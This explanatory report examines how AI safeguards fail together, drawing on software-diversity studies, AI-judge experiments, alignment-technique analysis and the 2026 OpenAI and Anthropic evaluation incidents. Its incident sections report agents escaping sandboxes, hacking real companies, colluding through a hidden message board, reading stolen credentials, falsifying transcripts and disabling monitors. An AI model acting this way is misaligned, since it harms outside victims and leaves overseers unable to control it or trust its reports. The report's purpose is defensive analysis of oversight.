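About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault occurred at both universities. For instance, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its results. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, since the specification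 was clear on these points.

These results fit Eckhardt and Lee's theory well. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. The original paper covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim that extra versions are useless, only that they may add less reliability than the independence calculation predicts.

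Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, against about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs drew the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes different. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several of the tools.

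Even so, voting helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. But more than half of the single programs' failures came from one terrible program, which two better ones can easily outvote. About 68% of the groups never failed, but those that did averaged 416 failures each, and none had more than 419. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, but had almost no effect on the shared mistake.

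Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks by giving twelve models 224 programming-contest problems. Majority votes among five programs raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Asking for a creative solution or for step-by-step reasoning barely changed which tests the programs failed, so giving the same model a new prompt looks like a poor way to get an independent check.

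Overlap was also greater on unusual inputs, such as the largest a program must accept. On these inputs, about 72% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with about 66% on ordinary inputs. All twelve models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

Developers can measure how often two checks fail together instead of assuming independence, but this works only when failures are fairly common. If two parts of a very reliable system fail together once in a million uses, a tester needs several million uses to see it happen a few times. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the failure rates that life-critical software requires. In their review,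 *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini see clear evidence that diversity helps but no agreement about how much, because the actual dependence between versions is hard to assess.

### AI models as judges and monitors

Developers increasingly use AI models to check other AI models, so it matters whether a second model catches what the first one missed. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this for checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. Four language models and a conventional program with 174 fixed rules judged the same 1,119 actions, 560 of which should be blocked.

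| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of the two judges missed a harmful action, the other also missed it about half the time, which corresponds to a β of about 46% in the beta-factor model. The rules' misses were almost independent of the judge's, so the rules made a much better backup than the second judge, even though they were less accurate.

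Yang also started with three judges and compared what a fourth check would add. Over the four possible trios, the rules caught 86 harmful actions that the judges had let through, while another judge caught 22. These totals count referrals to a human reviewer as misses. If referrals count as catches, the rules' lead shrinks to 31 against 21. A check's own accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a backup. An expanded set of rules had a 20% lower miss rate on its own but caught no additional actions that three judges had missed.

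The rules had been tuned by their developers on part of the test set, which gave them some advantage. On another set of actions, from a third party, every check missed most of the harmful ones, and the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' was about midway between what independence would produce and complete overlap. Mixing different kinds of check seems to help, but it may help less on unfamiliar problems.

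Two papers from 2025 suggest that AI models' mistakes could overlap more as the models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how similar models' answers are after adjusting for accuracy, since two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so shared difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason for the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often with more accurate models and with models that share a developer or a base architecture (the underlying design of the network).

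In code, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The studies used different measures and tasks, so it isn't clear which pattern will hold for monitors. A shared origin increased overlap in both the code experiments and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

### Seven alignment techniques, seven ways to fail

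The same problem affects attempts to train AI models to behave well. Dung and Mai put the chance of ten techniques all failing together at one in ten billion, if each fails 10% of the time independently of the others. Some variation in difficulty is enough to make that chance far higher. Suppose each technique fails 55% of the time in the hardest tenth of situations and 5% of the time in the rest. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, but all ten now fail together about once in 4,000 situations.

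Dung and Mai examined seven real techniques and asked which conditions might defeat several of them at once. Three are close to current practice: training on human ratings, training on ratings from an AI that follows written principles, and "weak-to-strong" training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty. "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs to solve, and developers train the next AI on the results.

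They then judged, from the literature and their own reasoning, whether each technique would have a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the extra cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
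| Models start faking good behaviour early in training | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate | |
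| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

The three techniques closest to current practice have nearly the same weaknesses. AI ratings and weak-to-strong training match on all seven conditions, and human ratings differ from them only on collusion. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share few weaknesses with these three, but they are the expensive techniques. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well because only the last condition defeats both. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails in the usual ways. Yang's fixed rules, a different kind of safeguard, are a measured example of this.

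Dung and Mai's analysis depends heavily on judgement, and they call it exploratory. They ran no experiments. Their text and table are also sometimes inconsistent. In the table, they list iterated amplification as having no problems with faking and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They describe extreme capability gains as a failure mode for Scientist AI in the text, but mark the same entry as unclear in the table.

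The scores also don't measure how likely each condition is, so two techniques that share one likely weakness could fail together more often than two that share five unlikely ones. Dung and Mai didn't score monitoring, evaluation or governance, which they describe as promising additions because they work so differently. The paper therefore gives good reason to doubt that a stack of similar training methods is a real backup, but its scores can't be used to estimate β for the whole safety programme.

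### When someone is looking for the gap

A serious objection to all these measurements is that they describe how often checks fail together on a typical mix of cases, and an intelligent adversary doesn't choose typical cases. Someone who wants to misuse a model will look for a request that gets past every safeguard, however rare such requests are in ordinary use. An AI model trying to hide its abilities or escape monitoring could do the same.

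In the earlier formulas, the adversary picks x. An adversary who uses only hard cases gets past both of the similar evaluation teams 49% of the time rather than 25%. Against the two complementary teams, the adversary gets past both 7% of the time with either kind of case, so choosing gains nothing. A defender facing such an adversary needs to know the worst case that all the layers share, and a correlation can't show that. Yang's rules and judge looked independent, yet seven of the 560 harmful actions got past both. Yang did not include an adversary that adapts to the checks, and warns developers not to treat the result as protection against one.

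Safeguards that share an origin are easier for an adversary to defeat. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers companies that use related AI models to write, defend and test software. An attack that works on one model often works on others with a similar structure, and tampered training data can affect every model that learns from it.

Measurements from ordinary use can still show that a backup is weak. If two monitors often fail together when nobody is trying to fool them, a determined adversary will make them fail together at least as often. A low correlation between their failures proves much less, so developers should follow it with a test in which skilled people try to defeat both layers at once. Such tests are possible. Yang cites an earlier study that measured how seven layers of defence against jailbreaks failed together under an adversary who adapted to them.

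The objection seems largely right for theft and deliberate misuse. It matters less when evaluators overlook a capability or an agent deletes the wrong files by mistake, because nobody is searching for a gap to exploit.

Ghanem suggests relying less on layers that an attacker can defeat in the same way. A conventional program that checks for a specific kind of error, or a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, doesn't share a language model's blind spots. But such checks cover only the faults they were designed for, so they can't replace broader monitoring. Ghanem also wants the authority to halt a system to be kept outside the shared technology, since someone who has compromised the underlying model may have compromised every check that runs on it.

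### What one developer's safety functions share

Organisations have traditionally sought independence by separating people. Under IEEE 1012, an engineering standard that Ghanem discusses, reviewers should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still use the same AI model, with the same blind spots. Teams inside one AI company usually share much more than that. How much this raises their joint failure rate is unknown, though the likely causes are easy to identify. Ghanem treats the claim that AI builders, defenders and testers all fail together as a hypothesis.

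One reason backups can fail together is that they share a base model, the general-purpose model from which a company makes more specialised ones. A developer has practical reasons to use its own models as monitors, since using another company's may mean sending confidential records to a competitor. The monitor may then share a base model with the system it watches, and perhaps with the assistant that wrote the code for the sandbox and the tests. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiments, voting among programs written by the same model gave about a quarter of the improvement it would have given if the programs' errors had been independent.

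If the sandbox, the monitor and the logs all depend on the same cloud accounts, a single stolen password or wrong setting could disable all of them. In the previous section's example, 4.4% of attempted harmful actions got past both the sandbox and the monitoring. If half of the sandbox failures also disable the monitor, that figure rises to 7.2%, even though neither part has become more prone to faults of its own.

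A deadline has a similar effect. When a release date moves earlier, evaluators cut tests, security engineers postpone fixes, and the people who review the evidence have less time to read it. Each function might cope with a rushed release if the others had time to spare, but they are all short of time at once. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, a rushed release is a hard case for every function, so success rates averaged over all releases make the programme look safer than it is.

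A shared manager can also make two checks fail together. If two evaluation teams report to the same executive, that person's doubts about a particular risk can stop both teams' warnings, and a cut to that executive's budget weakens both teams. This can happen even when both teams work as hard as ever, so it is separate from the problem of checkers who relax because they know someone else is checking.

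The hardest shared cause to notice is a wrong assumption about what models can do. If everyone at a company believes that its models can't yet find unknown flaws in well-defended software, the evaluators may not test for this ability, the security team may build a sandbox that is secure only if no such flaws exist, and the monitors may not look for attempts to use them. Each team does its job properly, but by a standard that rests on the wrong assumption. Ghanem notes that checking work against a specification can't reveal an error in the specification. An outside evaluator can help, but only if it chooses its own tests, because one that works from the developer's list of dangers will miss whatever the list leaves out.

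## What the 2026 evaluation incidents show about combined failures

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies had other safeguards that might have limited the damage. Some were switched off for the tests, some failed, and some worked but had no effect because nobody acted on their output.

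### A test that relied on its sandbox

The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an AI agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. In July 2026, OpenAI was running these exercises on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never intended to release. It turned off its misuse classifiers for the test because blocking attacks would have kept it from measuring how well the models could attack.

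Other safeguards were also absent, including some mentioned in OpenAI's technical report on the incident, such as the standing instructions that tell its public products to stay within bounds and "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. The monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but not the ExploitGym runs.

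Apart from general security alerts, that left only the sandbox. Its weak point was Artifactory, an internal service that supplied agents with software packages and had its own internet connection. Many workloads shared one set of login details for it. An agent that found the right flaw in Artifactory could get out to the internet. Agents could also use the service to leave each other messages.

Some of these gaps were unnecessary. A classifier that blocks attacks changes the result of a hacking test, but a monitor that only reads the record and alerts a person doesn't, unless that person stops the run. OpenAI could therefore have kept the monitors on and still measured the model's full ability.

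The sandbox also had to be ready before anyone knew how strong it needed to be. OpenAI had based its network restrictions on its understanding of the threat at the time, but the test was meant to measure that threat. The cautious approach is to build the sandbox for a much more capable model than the last one. OpenAI had tested this sandbox, but the agents got through it by combining flaws in Artifactory that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

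A fault in the test made an escape more likely, so a weakness in evaluation put extra strain on security. The test had 898 exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 unsolved exercises made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that couldn't solve an exercise rarely gave up, and many started looking for ways to cheat.

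### Warnings that didn't stop the tests

OpenAI's two reports describe several points at which people had evidence that something was wrong.

| Date in 2026 | Evidence | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
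| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared login and blocked the known route. Tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| July 19 | The security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face on July 20 |

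In the earlier fault tree for unauthorised actions, harm required the sandbox to fail along with either the detector or the response. Up to July 7, detection worked at least three times, but the response failed.

The June 27 decision was harder to make at the time than it is to criticise now. Agents in a hacking test are more or less expected to scan the network, so an alert about scanning is less informative there than it would be elsewhere. But the responders had already found that agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory and using it to reach other parts of the network. Eight days later, the leaders in charge of the next response, who could have kept the tests closed, didn't know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered.

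As a result, the early July repair addressed a break-in but not the larger problem. Responders closed the route they had found, but the agents could still reach Artifactory. Agents were back on the internet in the first minutes of July 8.

The late-May warning was probably the most valuable. OpenAI later found that some of its models, including the one behind most of the attack, had learned during training to communicate through improvised channels and had been rewarded for it. Stopping the run on June 27 would have ended one set of tests, but the model would have kept what it had learned. Ignoring the late-May warning made every later safeguard more likely to fail, which a calculation with fixed failure rates leaves out.

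Security failed first, but governance looks like the weakest function before July 7. People on call could have compensated for the broken sandbox but didn't. OpenAI had no rule ensuring that such a warning reached someone with full context and the authority to stop the work. Staffing was also part of the problem. OpenAI later concluded that recognising this kind of behaviour can require specialists in alignment and safety as well as security.

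After July 7, detection failed as well. Agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and no alarm at OpenAI led anyone to stop them. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. The alert of July 19 came only because agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems. They eventually gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. They were still gaining access more than four hours after the alert. By then they had read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used these to stop the tool from detecting them, but a detector isn't independent of the barrier it backs up if an intruder who gets past the barrier can obtain the detector's keys.

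### Twelve hundred agents

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board between July 8 and 13. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most never used the board.

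Some agents that found the board recognised that the others were hacking a real company and refused to help. But individual refusals are a poor safeguard when there are so many agents and a single one can cause harm. If each of 1,200 agents independently refused 99% of the time, the chance that all of them would refuse is about six in a million. These agents also weren't independent. One hesitated because its action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to.

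The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators write that they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

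The limits on the investigation's scope matter more here. OpenAI asked about model behaviour from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and repairs. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that very little is known about the attack on OpenAI's systems, which involved a model from the same family as Astra. The investigation gives good independent evidence of what the agents did at the height of the incident, but the account of how staff handled the warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

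### A warning that did lead to a pause

A collection of incidents will make backups look worse than they are, because there is usually less to report when a backup catches a failure early. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that went better, involving an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of its own staff, under monitoring.

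In use, the model did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It was once told to post some results only to the company's Slack, but the public project it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour getting around its sandbox to post them there. Earlier models had given up at that point. Another time, it disguised a login credential to get it past a scanner, and said so in its comments to the user.

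OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions through longer tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. Each step of a long plan can look harmless on its own. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and reported on July 20 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

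Evaluation was the weakest function here, and monitored use partly compensated for it because someone was prepared to act on what it revealed. However, other participants saw the GitHub post before OpenAI closed it and used its method in their own entries. That did no great damage, but a backup that starts with the first real misstep is acceptable only when first missteps do little harm. The replay was also a small test on known failures, and the model may not have attempted the same thing the second time.

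Access had been back for several weeks by July 20, so the pause must have come within weeks of the warnings about Artifactory. One part of OpenAI stopped using a model partly because it had escaped its sandbox, while at around the same time another part let a run continue after similar evidence. The company clearly could stop a model, so the difference may lie in who saw the evidence. Staff who want help with ordinary work see an escape as misconduct, but people supervising a hacking test can mistake it for part of the exercise.

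### Nobody was watching at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own cyber evaluations for escapes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 141,006 runs in which Claude, its family of models, could have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude broke into real systems. These six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation.

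The tests came from Irregular, a company that builds evaluation environments for Anthropic. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online, so these models didn't need to break out of anything. One attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. Another published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, and 15 real systems installed it. When a third couldn't reach its target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

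Anthropic named the checks that could have prevented this or made it less likely. Nobody had carefully tested every route to the internet before the evaluations began, and nobody was monitoring the logs in real time. Both companies could also have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Security was the weakest function, since the basic failure was an open connection that both companies believed was closed. Either company could have noticed, but this redundancy gives no protection if each relies on the other's understanding of the setup. Monitoring could easily have compensated. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so even a reviewer who checked once or twice a day might have interrupted some of them. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July, within a day of starting to look.

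The victims' own defences didn't provide a backup either. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion into its systems, but that one involved hundreds of agents over several days, while these attacks exploited weak passwords and other common security gaps. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, too late to protect the 15 affected systems.

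Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts. The company found them in August while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. It later found that the models had interpreted strong evidence of a real network in whatever way allowed them to continue. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the network was real, Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded the package, still attacked unless the evidence was unmistakable. The model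 in the third incident had stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it kept going in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. Anthropic still believes that isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But the models' judgement, the last safeguard left once the network was open, was weaker than the company had first thought.

Instructions were unclear in other organisations' tests too. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave it internet access. In the institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, nobody had told the agents explicitly what they could and couldn't do online. OpenAI reports that the institute considers this a possible cause of that model's unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's prompts hadn't said which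 systems were in scope either.

### Safeguards tested after the fact

Both developers say safeguards they already had, or have since built, would have caught much of this. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on. The company also says its monitoring, as it stood in late August, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

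These retrospective tests are weaker evidence than a safeguard that catches something nobody expected, because OpenAI already knew what had happened and had improved its monitors' ability to find exactly these behaviours for its review of past runs. The claim about the early alert also covers only detection, and when an alert reached staff on June 27, they let the run continue.

Monitors that read transcripts also depend on those transcripts being accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, always on a small scale, by making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be true if they concern different records, but they suggest that tests of these monitors should include falsified transcripts.

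Anthropic's retrospective tests are more informative because they include a failure. The cyber classifiers that ship with its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three main incidents, and classifiers from one of its coding products would have blocked two. New monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

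This was a common-cause failure. The model kept arguing that its targets weren't real, and the same argument stopped the monitor from catching it. The classifiers are a better backup here, but developers switch off such classifiers when they want to measure a model's full ability. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviours in the same tests. It is not yet known whether they will do as well on behaviour that Anthropic hasn't already studied.

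### OpenAI's repairs and the escape of September 20

OpenAI's August remedial plan has four parts: containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. For containment, OpenAI now requires untrusted code from models to run in separate virtual machines behind two layers of network restrictions, one around the sandbox and one around the wider computer cluster. It removed Artifactory from the research environment where the tests run, and is isolating or replacing other supporting services. It plans to have its own models attack these barriers regularly to find new gaps.

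OpenAI's plan addresses the single point of failure. A second network barrier helps only if one stolen account can't change both barriers, and the plan includes controls to stop a workload from rewriting its own restrictions. OpenAI is also adding sensors and decoys that should reveal an intruder, and it expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring in August.

The alignment work addresses what the late-May warning might have revealed. OpenAI is training models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of looking for a workaround, and is setting thresholds at which bad behaviour during training requires action. The incident response changes address the decisions of June 27 and July 7 by defining which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Staffing isn't one of the four parts, although OpenAI did move people to security,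 safety and alignment work, and its new alerts depend on someone being available day and night.

When OpenAI described these measures, several were still unfinished, including a tool for halting whole classes of evaluations and a system to end an evaluation automatically if on-call staff didn't respond.

On September 20, another OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, writes that this was the first such access OpenAI had reported since announcing its August improvements. The model was supposed to complete a search task offline. When its searches were unsuccessful, it tried to contact a public chatbot. The network blocked the direct request, but the model reached the chatbot through the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. It asked for the capital of France, got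 the right answer, and sent 18 more questions.

According to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish report based on OpenAI's timeline, the model received its first answer at 9:50, the monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02, a person acknowledged the alert at 10:05, and the run continued until 12:34. An automatic shutdown should have ended the run but didn't, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and someone stopped it by hand.

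Detection had improved greatly since July. It took 12 minutes, whereas more than 11 days had passed between the agents' return to the internet on July 8 and the alert that finally led OpenAI to the attack. The 12-minute detection is better evidence than any of the retrospective tests because it comes from a real escape by a route that OpenAI hadn't anticipated. Staffing also worked, at least in that someone was there and answered within three minutes.

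The run went on for about two hours longer than OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unresolved alerts allowed. Security failed first, and detection could have compensated but only shortened the incident. OpenAI had settled who could stop a run, but stopping one also requires a switch that works and someone who checks that it has worked. If the person who acknowledged the alert assumed that the automatic shutdown would end the run, the backup slowed the human response.

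The harm seems to have been small, because this model was only trying to get help with a search. But an agent can do more harm than that in two and a half hours. In July, agents took less than two hours to go from first running commands on one Hugging Face server to collecting cloud credentials from several.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the safety case for this run assumed that the model had no way onto the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it found one. The first assumption was false, and the second was true this time. In fault-tree terms, the argument as quoted covers the sandbox and the detector but not the response, meaning whoever or whatever would stop the model once the monitor had caught it.

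Even the second assumption didn't fully hold. DonanımHaber reported that OpenAI reviewed its records and found similar attempts to get network access, some of which its systems hadn't properly detected. A monitor can also fail because of the models it watches. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI agents doing internal coding work weakened or switched off misalignment monitoring in October.

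After the September escape, OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again itself. It added a second layer of network blocking and limited web requests to approved sites. It also decided to start a new run with more alignment training rather than resume training the model that had escaped.

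## When one safeguard can stand in for another

OpenAI switched off its misuse classifiers for the July hacking test because they would have spoiled the measurement. Other industries face similar choices. A shop's payment software may have a flaw the supplier hasn't fixed yet, and a chemical plant sometimes has to disable an automatic shutdown to test it. Standards bodies in those industries let work continue if another measure protects people about as well, and they have detailed rules for judging this.

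### Payment cards and government computers

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) sets security requirements for companies that handle payment-card data. A company may use a compensating control if a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint keeps it from meeting a requirement as written. The substitute must match the requirement's intent and rigour, provide a similar level of defence, and address any extra risk from not meeting the original requirement.

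It also has to go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements. For example, companies must encrypt certain administrator passwords in transit. A company that can't do this can't compensate by requiring complex passwords or locking out intruders after several wrong guesses, because the standard already requires both and neither makes a password harder to read as it crosses the network.

AI developers could easily fail this test. Suppose a developer turns off its classifiers for an evaluation and argues that the sandbox will contain the model. The evaluation needed a sandbox anyway, so the developer has removed one safeguard without adding another. Extending a monitor to the evaluation could count, even if the developer already requires it for other work, because the council may accept measures that are compulsory elsewhere but not for the item in question.

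The council also describes a substitute that could be good enough when a company can't fix a flaw in a network service because the supplier has no update yet. The company can divide up its internal network, let only the necessary devices connect to the service, and monitor all traffic to it for intrusions. These measures don't remove the flaw, but they make it harder for an attacker to reach or to exploit unnoticed.

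A substitute safeguard counts only from the day it starts, so a new one can't make up for a required task that a company skipped two quarters ago.

The company records the constraint, the remaining risk, and how it tested and will maintain the substitute. An assessor then reviews the substitute every year. The council explains in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* that anyone who helped design a control can't assess it. In *All About INFI*, a presentation for the council, O'Connor and Bloomfield say that neither poor planning nor business convenience counts as a constraint. An AI developer that wanted an exception because of a release date would probably be refused one under these rules.

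In *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes three baselines, or standard sets of security controls, one each for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. NIST's glossary entry *compensating controls* defines them as controls that replace baseline ones and give "equivalent or comparable protection". An older edition of NIST's guidance, reproduced in *Tailoring baseline security controls*, adds that organisations don't remove controls for operational convenience and that they document their reasons.

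"Similar" and "comparable" leave a lot to judgement. Chemical engineers try to put numbers on the question.

### Counting layers in a chemical plant

Layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an accident will happen despite a plant's safeguards. According to AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, the method gained support at a 1997 conference of the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), which published a book on it in 2001. The formula is

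accidents per year = f × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

Here f is the number of times a year the triggering event happens. PFD, the probability of failure on demand, is the chance that a layer fails when the plant needs it. The failure rates multiply, as they do for any parts in parallel.

In an example from Kenexis' training course *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a control system fails once in ten years, and an operator and a valve each fail to respond one time in ten, so an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If the company's target is once in 10,000 years, the company needs another layer that fails no more than one time in ten.

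In the Kenexis course, engineers can count a safeguard as a layer in the formula only if it is designed for the specific hazard, is independent of the triggering event and of the other layers, can be checked, and reduces the risk at least tenfold. When one cause could disable two layers, analysts should count only one of them, according to Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, and the cautious choice is the less reliable one. In another Kenexis example, a fault in a distillation column's control system lets pressure build up. The analysts credit the relief valve with a hundredfold reduction but give no credit to the control system's interlock or to the operator.

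Many AI safeguards would have trouble qualifying. The AI judges in Yang's comparison each missed 10.5% of harmful actions, and a tenfold reduction requires missing no more than 10%. Human responders can qualify, but Kenexis lets analysts count the operator only once per accident, and only if someone is always at the alarm, knows what to do and has about 20 minutes to do it. So if a developer replaces a network barrier with a second monitor, and both monitors rely on the same on-call engineer to stop the run, the second monitor doesn't make up for the lost barrier.

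### Switching off a layer for a test

Suppose AI agents at a company try to cross a security boundary ten times a year, for example by reaching the internet from a closed test. The company has a network barrier and a monitor that can halt the run. The two safeguards fail independently, each one time in ten. The company can expect 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 harmful events a year, or one every ten years. If it switches off the monitor for testing, it can expect 10 × 0.1 = 1 a year.

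What happens next depends on the substitute.

| In place of the monitor | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| An independent layer that fails one time in ten | 0.1 |
| An independent layer that fails three times in ten | 0.3 |
| A layer that fails one time in ten overall, but half the time when the barrier fails | 0.5 |

The last substitute is as reliable as the original monitor but provides much less protection, because it often fails together with the barrier. LOPA would give it no credit, which is too harsh if the estimate of one half is right. But developers rarely have a good estimate of this number before something goes wrong, so the strict rule seems sensible.

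Turning the monitor off for even a short hacking test can add a lot of risk, because such tests tend to provoke the behaviour that the monitor is there to stop. If the monitor is off for two weeks a year, the expected number of harmful events rises from 0.1 to about 0.13 when attempts are spread evenly over the year, but to 0.55 when half of them happen in those two weeks.

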